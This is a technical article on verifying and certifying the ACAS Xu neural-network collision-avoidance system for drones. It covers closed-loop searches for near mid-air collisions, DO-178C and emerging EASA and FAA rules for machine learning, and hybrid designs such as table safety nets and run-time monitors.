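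In the slow-intruder case, the aircraft are on a collision course and have more than two minutes to resolve it. When the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. In the same second, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump in bearing the likely cause of the near mid-air collision (NMAC) about 17 seconds later.

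#### Where the rounded system is safe

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second. They proved the rounded system safe on a finer grid after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. When they extended the range down to 950 ft per second, the proof failed and the search found the fast-ownship encounter.

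This result has little practical use, since 1,000 ft per second is about 590 knots. The analysis also checks for an NMAC only once a second, so it could miss one if two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft per second flew into and out of the 500 ft circle between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to continuous time.

Bak and Tran succeeded more easily at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 ft per second, where they proved the rounded 45-network array safe in 60.6 seconds. Their proof took at most a little over two processor-hours, assuming all 128 virtual processors on their computer were busy throughout, while the analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227. However, their faster method allows for less variation, because it always assumes that the intruder flies straight and that turns are perfect.

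### Why random simulation rarely finds these encounters

Bak and Tran compared their search with random simulation under the same ideal assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft that were losing vertical separation.

| | Same altitude | Losing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
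| Fastest ownship in any simulated NMAC | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

About one simulation in 88,000 ended in an NMAC when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million when their separation changed. A single batch of simulations with changing separation would usually contain no NMACs, even though the system is unsafe.

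According to one sentence in the paper, most of the failures at the same altitude had a slow intruder and a fast ownship. But in the reported averages the intruder was faster, at 998 ft per second compared with 133 for the ownship.

Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole range, rather than in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, so these rates do not estimate the risk in service. For the same reason, their results do not contradict the 2018 simulations of the array by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen. Those simulations included sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders, so an NMAC could have come from either of these or from the logic. With ideal sensors and a predictable intruder, as in Bak and Tran's work, an NMAC can only come from the logic.

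### Is the compression to blame?

"Unsafe" in the paper's title means that NMACs can happen, not that they are common. Three of the four encounters also involve extreme speeds, with the intruder flying at about 650 knots or more, close to the speed of sound. The fourth, the slow-intruder encounter, is more realistic, with the drone flying at 66 knots and the intruder at 231.

These failures were avoidable, although any logic will fail in some encounters, such as when a fast intruder keeps turning towards a slow ownship. Here the intruder flies straight and starts more than 60,760 ft away, so even the fastest intruder needs at least 46 seconds to reach the ownship. In 30 seconds, the ownship can turn 90 degrees and end up 1,910 ft to one side, even at its lowest speed. In two of the four encounters, the ownship would have been safe if it had never turned.

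Bak and Tran did not run their search on the table that the networks approximate, so it is less clear whether the failures come from the networks or from the table. Dynamic programming minimises the expected cost against an intruder that may turn at random, so the table could also perform badly against some intruders that fly straight. In that case, a network that copied the table perfectly would perform badly against them too.

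The slow-intruder encounter is the best evidence of a fault in the compression. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees describe the same situation, so a correctly computed table should give them the same scores. But a network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its input range, and nothing in its structure forces it to score them the same. Designers could try to remove this difference in scores by replacing the bearing with x and y coordinates, as Julian and Kochenderfer did in HorizontalCAS.

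Researchers could test whether compression caused the NMACs in the other encounters by running the same backward search on the prototype table, or by replaying the published encounters with it. If the table avoided the NMACs, the compression caused them. The search only needs to find the advisory for each grid box, and a table read by nearest-neighbour lookup already rounds its inputs to a grid. Boniol and colleagues compared the networks with newer tables, but only on single advisories, so their comparison does not answer the question.

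The title also limits the finding to the compression of an "early prototype", so these NMACs are not evidence against the published ACAS Xu standard.

### Closed-loop tests since 2022

Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed a set of closed-loop benchmarks in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* to encourage more work on whole encounters. The benchmarks make different assumptions about the system. Sheikhi and Bak ran random simulations to estimate how close each property is to the boundary between safe and unsafe, since properties near the boundary are the most useful for testing verification methods. They also supplied Python code with two models of flight, the simple one described above and one based on the F-16 fighter.

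According to Ladner and colleagues, the main ACAS Xu benchmark in the 2026 verification competition still tests only single outputs, so a program can complete it without simulating aircraft motion.

Engineering software has begun to combine the two kinds of check. MathWorks' example *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* verifies properties of the 45 networks, then connects them to an aircraft model in the simulation program Simulink and tests the complete system in chosen scenarios. These tests can reveal a closed-loop failure but cannot prove that there is none.

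## Why can a neural network not simply replace the table in certified avionics?

Even if researchers retrained the ACAS Xu networks until a backward search found no more near mid-air collisions (NMACs), a manufacturer could not simply load them into certified equipment. Regulators approve airborne software based on evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked it, and much of that evidence is suited to designs written by people. Some of it does not work for a trained network, and the rules meant to cover such networks are unfinished.

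### How regulators approve airborne software

Engineers first define an aircraft's functions, such as collision avoidance, then the systems that perform them, then the software and hardware items in each system. In a *functional hazard assessment*, they list the ways each function can fail and rate the worst effect of each failure. Collision avoidance can fail by giving no advisory when one is needed, or by advising a manoeuvre into traffic. The second failure can be worse, because the aircraft might otherwise have passed safely.

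The rating determines the software's assurance level. DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, has five:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous, with a large loss of safety margin | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
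| D | Minor | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | No requirement |

Engineers estimate failure rates for hardware but not for software. Electronic parts break at random, while a software error is in the design from the first flight and takes effect whenever the triggering input occurs. DO-178C therefore concentrates on how developers avoid and find errors.

The evidence links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, if a system must not advise a descent within 1,000 ft of the ground, engineers write this as a high-level software requirement. They then refine it into a low-level requirement detailed enough to code from, such as "if the height is below 1,000 ft, add a large cost to every descend advisory". A programmer turns that into an if-statement, and a tester tries it at 999, 1,000 and 1,001 ft. Records link the steps in both directions,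 so engineers can find functions that are missing because a requirement was never coded, as well as code that traces to no requirement and may do something nobody intended.

*Structural coverage* is a check on the requirement-based tests, in which a tool records which parts of the code they run. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does not belong in the code. At Level B, the tests must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "the intruder is near and closing", three tests show this: near and closing, near but not closing, and closing but not near.

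### Why a fixed table fits

In DO-178C, a *parameter data item* is a file that changes what a program does without changing the program itself. Engineers may verify it separately from the code. They have to show through tests that the program correctly handles any file with the permitted structure, and check that every value in the actual file is correct.

Both tasks are manageable for the ACAS Xu tables. The code that reads them follows the same few steps for every state, so engineers can test it thoroughly on a small made-up table. DO-386 supplies the values, so a manufacturer can confirm that the file in its unit matches the published one bit for bit.

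The evidence that the published advisories are good comes from the simulations and flight tests behind the standard, not from this comparison. Responsibility could be divided the same way for networks. If RTCA published the weights of 45 networks instead of the tables, a manufacturer could check a file of weights just as easily. The standards committees would then have to answer the hard questions, which a manufacturer that trained its own networks would have to answer alone.

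### Tracing and testing the weights

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed whether existing standards suit machine learning. The report concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

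*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses ACAS Xu to explore what could fill the gap. The paper interprets a draft standard and warns that the final objectives could differ. It proposes patterns for an *assurance case*, a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. For instance, the claim that a network gives acceptable advisories could be divided into claims about the table's grid points, the inputs between them, and the avionics computer. Each obstacle below falls under one of these claims.

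The first reason is traceability. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, places the break in traceability between the functional requirements and the low-level design, which for a network means its structure and weights. The code that multiplies and adds still traces to that design in the normal way. But no one can identify which of the almost 600,000 weights in the 45-network array make the system hold a turn. An engineer also cannot correct a bad advisory by editing one weight, because each weight affects the scores over much of the input range. The engineer has to retrain the network and check it all again.

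A table's scores do not trace to separate written requirements either, since each results from the whole model of costs and probabilities. But the table is traceable in a way the network is not, because each score belongs to a known state. An engineer can look up a score, compare it with the specified value, and change it without affecting distant states. This remains true with interpolation, because each entry affects only the cells around it.

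The prototype table can serve as the network's requirement because it gives the correct scores for every one of its states. Most machine learning lacks this advantage. For example, engineers can't write down the correct output for every possible picture of a runway. Even with the table as the requirement, though, nobody can trace that requirement to particular weights.

#### Full coverage from one test

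Structural coverage is a weak check on a neural network because almost any input runs all the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Suppose a training fault in the two-unit network from the discussion of verifiers, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), reduces the weight on the second unit's output from 1 to 0.9. If the same code handles both units, a test at x = 0.5 runs every line. It also takes both branches of the ReLU decision, because the first unit's input is positive and the second's is negative. The output is the correct 0.5, so the test passes with full coverage. But the output is wrong for every negative x. At x = −0.5, for example, it is 0.45 instead of 0.5.

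A single table lookup can also run most of the code that reads the table, whether or not the code interpolates, but it reveals nothing about the other 120 million states. Engineers therefore check the table's data separately. They can check a network's weights in the same way only if a standard specifies those weights. Otherwise, they have to judge the network by its outputs.

### Matching the standard

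Manufacturers may implement ACAS Xu however they like, as long as their equipment produces the outputs in the standard's test suite. The single network of 2016 gave a different advisory from the prototype table in about 2% of states, or about 2.4 million states. If a suite consisted of 100 random states and required the table's advisory in each, such a network would have only a 13% chance of passing. If the 100 states were drawn only from those that call for a turn, where the network changed at least 6% of the advisories, the chance would be at most about 0.2%. Real test cases are chosen deliberately rather than at random, but a manufacturer could hardly rely on a network with this error rate to pass.

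Many of the differences between the network and the table may be harmless, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores. A conformity test can account for this only if it allows a tolerance. The public networks would also need retraining before such a test made sense, because they copy a prototype and not the tables in DO-386.

This obstacle applies to any compression that loses information. The origami method's most accurate version had a policy error of 0.34%, which gives it a 71% chance of passing 100 random tests but only a 3% chance of passing 1,000. An uncompressed table can also fail if the equipment reads it differently from how the standard does, because interpolation and nearest-neighbour lookup sometimes select different advisories.

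US rules allow a manufacturer to deviate from an FAA technical standard order if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. A manufacturer using a network would have to show this from how the network performs in encounters, instead of showing that its outputs match the table's. It would need evidence like the 2018 simulations, but for the tables in DO-386, and would have to justify any extra reversals in the network's advisories.

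### Between the grid points

With nearest-neighbour lookup, every input takes the scores of a grid point, so a check of all the entries covers every possible input. Interpolation introduces new behaviour. In this example the highest score is best, and the last column gives the advisory that the system would choose:

| Position | Left turn | Clear of conflict | Right turn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
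| First grid point | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | Left turn |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Right turn |
| Second grid point | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Clear of conflict |

The system turns right halfway between two grid points, even though it would not turn right at either one. But each interpolated score is an average of the scores at the surrounding grid points, so it always lies within their range, and engineers can work out every advisory that could occur.

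A network has no such limit. Take this one, with an input x between grid points at 0 and 1:

y = 4 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 8 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 4 ReLU(x − 0.75)

Suppose a neural network outputs 0 at two adjacent grid points, where the table also has 0, but outputs 1 halfway between them. Comparing the network with every table entry would not reveal this bump, however large it was.

Formal proofs can close this gap. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use them in place of some tests. Developers could try to prove that, within each cell of the grid, the network gives only advisories that the table gives at the surrounding points. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of HorizontalCAS took about 0.011 processor-seconds per cell. At that rate, the roughly 120 million cells of the ACAS Xu prototype would take about 15 processor-days, but the public ACAS Xu networks are larger, so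 each check would take longer.

Two problems are therefore more serious than computing time. The proof would fail wherever the network disagrees with the table at a grid point, so engineers would have to justify those regions some other way. They would also have to show that the verifier is reliable enough to replace a test, and several research verifiers have had bugs.

### Training, rounding and timing

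A certified ACAS Xu unit would hold one frozen set of network weights, so it would always give the same output for the same input on the same computer. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs produce different networks, but the weights no longer change once they are frozen. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise describe the outputs of trained models as "neither random nor unpredictable". EUROCAE's web page on the committee, *WG-114*, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for ACAS Xu.

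Training data is a smaller problem here than in most projects. The developer of a camera system has to show that its training images represent what the aircraft will encounter and that people have labelled them correctly. For ACAS Xu, the training data is the table, which contains every grid state and its scores. But the 2018 team altered some scores before training, and a mistake in the software that altered them would affect the network without appearing in the avionics code.

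Whether the training software needs qualification depends on how much the developer relies on it. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A developer can check a network's output at every grid point, but needs proofs to verify it between grid points. A similar question applies to the program that computes the score table, but the committees check that program's output by testing the finished table.

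Rounding can also change an advisory. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor used for training may add a network's products in a different order from the avionics computer. This can change the advisory only when two scores are almost equal. Interpolation has the same problem because it involves sums of up to 64 weighted scores. DO-178C's existing remedy, testing on the target computer, applies to both the network and interpolation.

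A network's worst-case running time is easier to establish than a table's. Developers have to show that software meets its deadline in the worst case, which is hard if the amount of work depends on the input. Each of the public networks performs 13,000 multiplications for any input, so 500 evaluations need 6.5 million. Table lookups need little arithmetic, but they fetch entries from scattered parts of a large memory, and the time this takes can vary.

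### What the unfinished rules would require

#### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard to supply the missing steps between a system requirement and a trained model. Conventional code around the model would remain under DO-178C. The draft groups one or more models and the data processing they need into a *machine learning constituent*. For ACAS Xu, the constituent could contain the 45 networks and the code that scales their inputs.

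A neural network trained to copy the table and then frozen is within the draft's technical scope. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue covers models that learn offline from examples with known answers and do not change in service. Developers would have to set requirements for performance and data quality, and provide more evidence for more serious hazards.

The first issue of the standard only goes up to Level C, and ACAS Xu may need a higher level. The hazard assessment determines the level, which depends on the drone and its airspace, but an advisory that causes a collision could well be rated hazardous, which means Level B. The standard would then offer no route to approval, however closely the network matched the table.

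The standard is also late. When EUROCAE opened a public consultation in August 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but was still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It plans to publish a separate report on use cases by mid-2027, and the committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard.

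#### EASA's concept paper and rulemaking

Under EASA's approach, called *learning assurance*, developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model also performs well on inputs outside its training data. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, divides these requirements into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe most of the objectives below, and the last column applies them to the ACAS Xu prototype.

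| Objective | What the developer must do | For a copy of the table |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the conditions in which the model must work | Set limits on distance, angles and speeds |
| DM-07, DM-08 | Show that the data is complete and correct | Compare the training data with the table, and justify every change |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Measure performance on independent data | Test states that were not used in training |
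| LM-03 | Identify the training tools, and qualify them if relying on them | Check the outputs instead, where possible |
| LM-04 | Put a numerical bound on errors for new inputs | Bound the errors between grid points |
| LM-06 | Show that moving the model to the aircraft does no harm | Repeat the comparison on the avionics computer |

Independent test data is hard to find because the 2016 team trained the network on the whole table. One possible source is the grid points that engineers removed from the original dynamic programming output. These have known scores and lie between the training points, so they could test the network at points missing from the smaller table.

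*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works through the first of these objectives for PYCASX, a Python system based on VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS that uses neural networks to compress their logic. The paper limits PYCASX to one class of European airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 ft, and to aircraft that broadcast their positions and fly no faster than 600 knots.

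The choice of limits can have a large effect on the safety argument. Three of the four NMACs that Bak and Tran described in the 45-network array involved intruders faster than 600 knots, so the PYCASX speed limit would exclude those three but not the fourth. The array covers only ownship speeds above about 59 knots, while the PYCASX limits start at zero, so the two ranges would have to be reconciled. Werner and colleagues address only some of EASA's objectives and do not claim a complete assurance case.

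EASA also requires explanations suited to the user. An engineer needs enough insight to investigate a fault, while a remote pilot needs to understand an advisory within seconds. Replacing the table with a network makes the engineer's task harder. The pilot sees neither weights nor table entries, so a display of the intruder and the advised turn would work equally well with a network or a table.

Assurance level is a barrier here, as it is under the joint standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially accept only applications with no machine learning in Level A or B items. A developer cannot claim a lower level because the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA can already consider individual projects below Level B under special conditions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

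The general rules are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal was to apply it to particular areas of aviation in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards requirements for particular areas in September 2026.

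EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may not be present during the operation. ACAS Xu would probably count as assistance when a remote pilot carries out its advisories. Connecting it to the autopilot would give the network more authority and put it in a higher category.

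#### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA starts from individual projects. Its Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance, published in 2024, is a strategy, not a standard that a manufacturer can certify against. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its principles, developers should use existing methods unless these are clearly insufficient, begin with less critical functions, and remain accountable for what the system does. The roadmap separates *learned* AI, which is fixed before use, from *learning* AI, which continues to change. The first approvals will cover only learned AI, the category that includes a frozen ACAS Xu network.

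The FAA settles the new questions through an *issue paper*, an agreement with one applicant on how to show compliance. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, has obtained one for a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a method that requires too much calculation for the onboard computer, much as the proposed ACAS Xu network would replace a table that requires too much storage. Collins described the network, the conditions for its use, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could satisfy the rules.

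An ACAS Xu applicant could follow the same procedure. DO-178C would still cover timing and ordinary code, and the issue paper would have to specify how to verify the weights, the network's outputs for inputs between grid points, and its departures from the standard's tables. But Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, in which the pilot considers each recommendation before acting. The agreement therefore does not establish what evidence the FAA would accept for a network whose advisory a remote pilot must follow within seconds, even if it contradicts a controller's instructions.

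## Could a network be certified with a table or checker beside it?

Several teams have proposed designs that do not rely on the network alone, to make it easier to certify. These designs keep part of the table, restrict the inputs so that engineers can test every case before flight, or add a monitor that can override the network.

### Keeping the table where the proof fails

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues treat the table as the specification and use proofs to find where a network departs from it. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. The network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there is also the table's advisory for at least one corner. For the boxes that fail, the aircraft carries the table's own entries as a *safety net*. In flight, a check module finds the box containing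 the current state, then reads the table entries if the box failed or runs the network if it passed.

Suppose that distance is the only input, and that the table advises a strong left turn at 1,000 and 2,000 ft and clear of conflict (COC) at 3,000 and 4,000 ft. A network that switches from the turn to COC at 1,800 ft gives these results:

| Box | Table's advisories at the corners | Network's advisories in the box | Result |
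|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 ft | Strong left | Strong left, COC | Fails, so the table entries stay on board |
| 2,000–3,000 ft | Strong left, COC | COC | Passes |
| 3,000–4,000 ft | COC | COC | Passes |

The network may therefore switch anywhere between 2,000 and 3,000 ft, but not outside that box.

Damour and colleagues tried this with τ at zero and the speeds fixed at 438 ft per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, which left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a verifier that uses fast approximate bounds, took about 15 minutes per design. It can prove that a box passes but not that it fails, so the slower verifiers Reluplex and Planet checked the undecided boxes, which took between 48 and 63 hours.

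With the public networks, the list of failed boxes was 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that means about 13% of the boxes failed. For two designs that the team trained itself, the list was about 4 kB, or less than 0.1% of the boxes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, give larger lists for the same two designs, 162 kB and 39 kB, which would be 2.2% and 0.5% of the boxes.

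The accounts also differ on the size of the networks. Christensen and colleagues cite 122 MB for the design with six hidden layers of 50 units, but 45 networks of that shape need only about 2.4 MB. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, gives a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB, which is close to the calculated size.

These percentages make the result look better than it is, because most boxes are far from any danger. COC makes up 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 ft but only 15% below 5,000 ft, and the networks were less accurate at short range. The proofs also cover only one pair of speeds. Damour and colleagues chose it as usually the worst case, but Bak and Tran found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with very slow drones, which is a reason to check other speeds. Covering all speeds at τ = 0 would take 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, verification would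 take eight months instead of 48 hours, although many processors could share the work and verifiers have become much faster since 2021.

A harder problem is that the proof covers only the best advisory, not the scores behind it. A network can pass in every box and still give a different advisory from the table once ACAS Xu adjusts, averages or combines those scores. Developers could instead require every score to stay within a set distance of the table's score, but more boxes would then fail, and the aircraft would have to carry more of the table.

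The 2021 paper partly allows for such gaps. Its 120-element argument for certification includes simulated encounters that compare the hybrid with the full table, in case box-by-box agreement is not enough.

### Rounding the inputs so that every case can be run

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, remove the need for a proof by rounding each input to the nearest value on the table's grid before it reaches the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

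The developers of the original table could not release it for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard adapted HorizontalCAS to cover several speeds. For one previous advisory and one value of τ, their grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 relative headings and four speeds for each aircraft, or 860,672 combinations. They trained a small network with five hidden layers of 50 units and a large one with seven layers of 100:

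| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Running every grid point | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Checking Property 9 by running its 60 grid points | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Proving Property 9 with ReluVal, without rounding | 0.622 s | 171 s |

The enumeration used one processor core, while ReluVal used several. At the small network's rate, one core could evaluate all 120 million states of the ACAS Xu prototype in under a minute. Rounding added about 2% to the running time.

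Enumeration also avoids the rounding errors that affect verifiers. If engineers run the cases on the avionics computer itself, they record the outputs it will produce in flight, including any arithmetic errors. Enumeration also doesn't require a verifier, whose bugs could cause engineers to miss a failure.

Rounding loses no accuracy at the grid points, where the inputs do not change. Between them, it can shift the input position of an intruder 20,000 ft away by almost 1,600 ft to one side, because the grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart. Jia and Rinard did not simulate encounters to measure the effect. They argue that rounding is acceptable because the ACAS Xu table also worked well in simulation with nearest-neighbour lookup, which rounds its inputs in the same way.

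The main weakness of this idea is that rounding the inputs turns the network into a nearest-neighbour table with a few percent of its advisories changed. The network no longer varies smoothly between grid points, which was the proposed explanation for how it could be safer than its table, so its only remaining advantage is that it uses less memory.

Jia and Rinard suggest using a finer grid to recover some of the smoothness. Halving the spacing of all five inputs would give roughly 32 times as many points, which the small network could evaluate in about 12 seconds. The table has no entries at the new points, so engineers could check properties there but not agreement with the table.

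Running every input also doesn't show what happens over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran later extended rounding to the aircraft's positions and velocities so that they could analyze this.

#### Correcting the entries that changed

Once engineers have run the network at every grid point, they know which advisories it gets wrong and can store the correct ones alongside it. Christensen and colleagues built such a system for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and published the code. The software rounds the state to the nearest grid point, looks for that point in the list of corrections, and runs the network only if the point is not listed. The result matches the table's advisory at every grid point regardless of the network's accuracy, though a less accurate network needs a longer list.

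They trained the networks to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing its score. For small networks, this shortened the typical list by at least a factor of ten. They suspect that HorizontalCAS networks make many of their errors where the bearing jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, the same jump that Bak and Tran blamed for an NMAC. They propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which do not jump.

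The table shows the sizes in MiB, a unit about 5% larger than a megabyte. The last column is a calculation of what a plain list of the best advisory in every state would need, at one byte each:

| System | Network correct | Networks | Corrections | Total | Plain list of advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 | 1.54 | 4.76 | 2.1 |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 | 221.40 | 222.83 | 34.8 |

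Christensen and colleagues describe the totals as reductions of almost a thousandfold and more than tenfold, but relative to a 4 GiB table for the much larger ACAS Xu. For both systems they compressed, a plain list would be smaller than the hybrid. The HorizontalCAS networks alone are larger than the list.

Part of the excess comes from how the software stores the corrections. The VerticalCAS list uses about 280 bytes for each state, though 17 would be enough, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. But a plain list could also be reduced, to 17.4 MiB, because four bits are enough to encode any of the nine advisories.

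The design answers some certification objections. EASA asks developers to bound a network's errors on new inputs, and here the errors are zero at every input that can reach the network. Speed is not an obstacle either, since computing an advisory takes less than 0.06 milliseconds on a workstation. But Christensen and colleagues go too far in saying that the approach guarantees "100% correct outputs" as EASA requires. The outputs are correct only in that they match the table on the grid, and the networks do not produce usable scores. EASA's initial limit on machine learning in the most critical software would still apply, because the network supplies nearly every advisory.

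### A monitor that can overrule the network

*Run-time assurance* is meant to limit the harm from a network's errors. A monitor checks each output, and a simpler backup takes over when the monitor rejects one. Engineers then verify the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism to the standard that the network cannot meet. ASTM's F3269 describes this arrangement for drones that contain "complex functions", such as neural networks. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that the network can still behave unexpectedly within this arrangement, but that this cannot affect safety. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems.

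The arrangement suits tasks where danger is easy to recognise and there is an obvious way to avoid it. For a drone that has to stay inside a boundary, the monitor can compare the distance to the boundary with the room needed to turn, and the backup can turn the drone around. A drone flying straight at the boundary at 200 ft per second, and able to turn at 3 degrees per second, needs 3,820 ft to turn without crossing it.

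A collision avoidance network has no such safe fallback. COC may leave the drone on a collision course, and any fixed turn would sometimes steer it into the intruder. In an example from Cofer (2023), a Boeing collision avoidance network unrelated to ACAS Xu did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. To catch that fault, a monitor would have to determine that the drone should turn, and a backup would have to determine which way, so they would need to make the same decisions as the network.

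#### When should the monitor step in?

Suppose a drone flying at 200 ft per second meets an intruder head-on at the same altitude, and the intruder is flying at 185 ft per second. If the intruder flies straight, the drone can still avoid an NMAC by starting a strong turn when they are about 3,800 ft apart, ten seconds before they would meet. A monitor that waits until then rarely interferes with the network. But if the intruder turns towards the same side as the drone at 3 degrees per second, it moves about 480 ft sideways in those ten seconds, almost as far as the drone does, and the two nearly collide.

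The monitor has to act earlier to guard against that, so it will overrule the network in many encounters that would have ended safely. Unless the monitor weighs how likely each turn is, as the ACAS Xu table does, it will either miss dangers or bring back unnecessary alerts.

The geometric conditions that Jeannin and colleagues proved for vertical advisories could make a more principled monitor. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, used a proved set of safe actions of this kind to check vertical collision avoidance networks before flight. In level-flight encounters, they found unsafe advisories after each of the six previous advisories to climb or descend, with 5,259 to 49,428 unsafe regions per previous advisory. In one example, the network wrongly reversed a climb into a descent.

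A monitor based on the same conditions could block such advisories in flight, and it would need little memory because it evaluates formulas. But it would override the network often, sometimes unnecessarily. When Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked networks against similar conditions in 2019, some of the failures arose only because the conditions were too strict. The monitor's conditions also cover climbs and descents, not the turns that the 45-network array advises.

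#### Who backs up the backup?

Work on run-time assurance usually treats collision avoidance as the safeguard, not as the system that needs one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) studies a network that flies an aircraft in formation while the assurance system prevents collisions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* gives an existing automatic system for avoiding other aircraft as an example of run-time assurance, and notes that it contains no machine learning. ACAS Xu is the same kind of last resort, so a backup for it would have to be another collision avoidance system. If that backup were the ACAS Xu table, the network would save no memory.

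A monitor could still be useful if it only vetoed clearly counterproductive turns rather than choosing the best manoeuvre. For example, it could replace a turn with COC if flying straight would keep the aircraft at least 4,000 ft apart whenever they are close in altitude, and the turn would bring them closer. Assuming the intruder keeps flying straight, this rule would have prevented two of the four NMACs that Bak and Tran describe. In the other two, the monitor would have had to choose a better turn, so the rule is too weak to support the network's safety case on its own.

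### Is it simpler to keep the table?

The alternative is to store the table itself, using conventional compression or more memory. Folding and decision trees did not meet the 120 MB target without changing many advisories. But the hybrid designs guarantee only the best advisory, so they should be compared with a table that also stores only the best advisory.

The ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues compressed have about 450 million states in total. These are rough estimates for the same number of states:

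| Design | Estimated size | Advisories | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, two bytes per score | 4.5 GB | Exact | Exact |
| Plain list of advisories, three bits each | 170 MB | Exact | None |
| Binary decision diagrams | 30 MB | Exact | None |
| Rounded networks with corrections | 10–110 MB | Exact on the grid | Approximate or none |
| Rounded networks alone | 2–11 MB | A few percent changed | Approximate |

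The corrected networks' memory range depends on their accuracy. At five bytes per correction, networks that are right in 95.4% of states, the rate Christensen and colleagues report for one of the 2021 designs, would need about 104 MB of corrections. At the 99.65% reached on HorizontalCAS, they would need 8 MB, but that system has only three inputs per network and is much easier to learn. The hybrid would be smaller than the decision diagrams only if its networks were right in about 99% of states. Otherwise, the hybrid takes more memory to produce the same advisories, and a manufacturer also has to justify the network.

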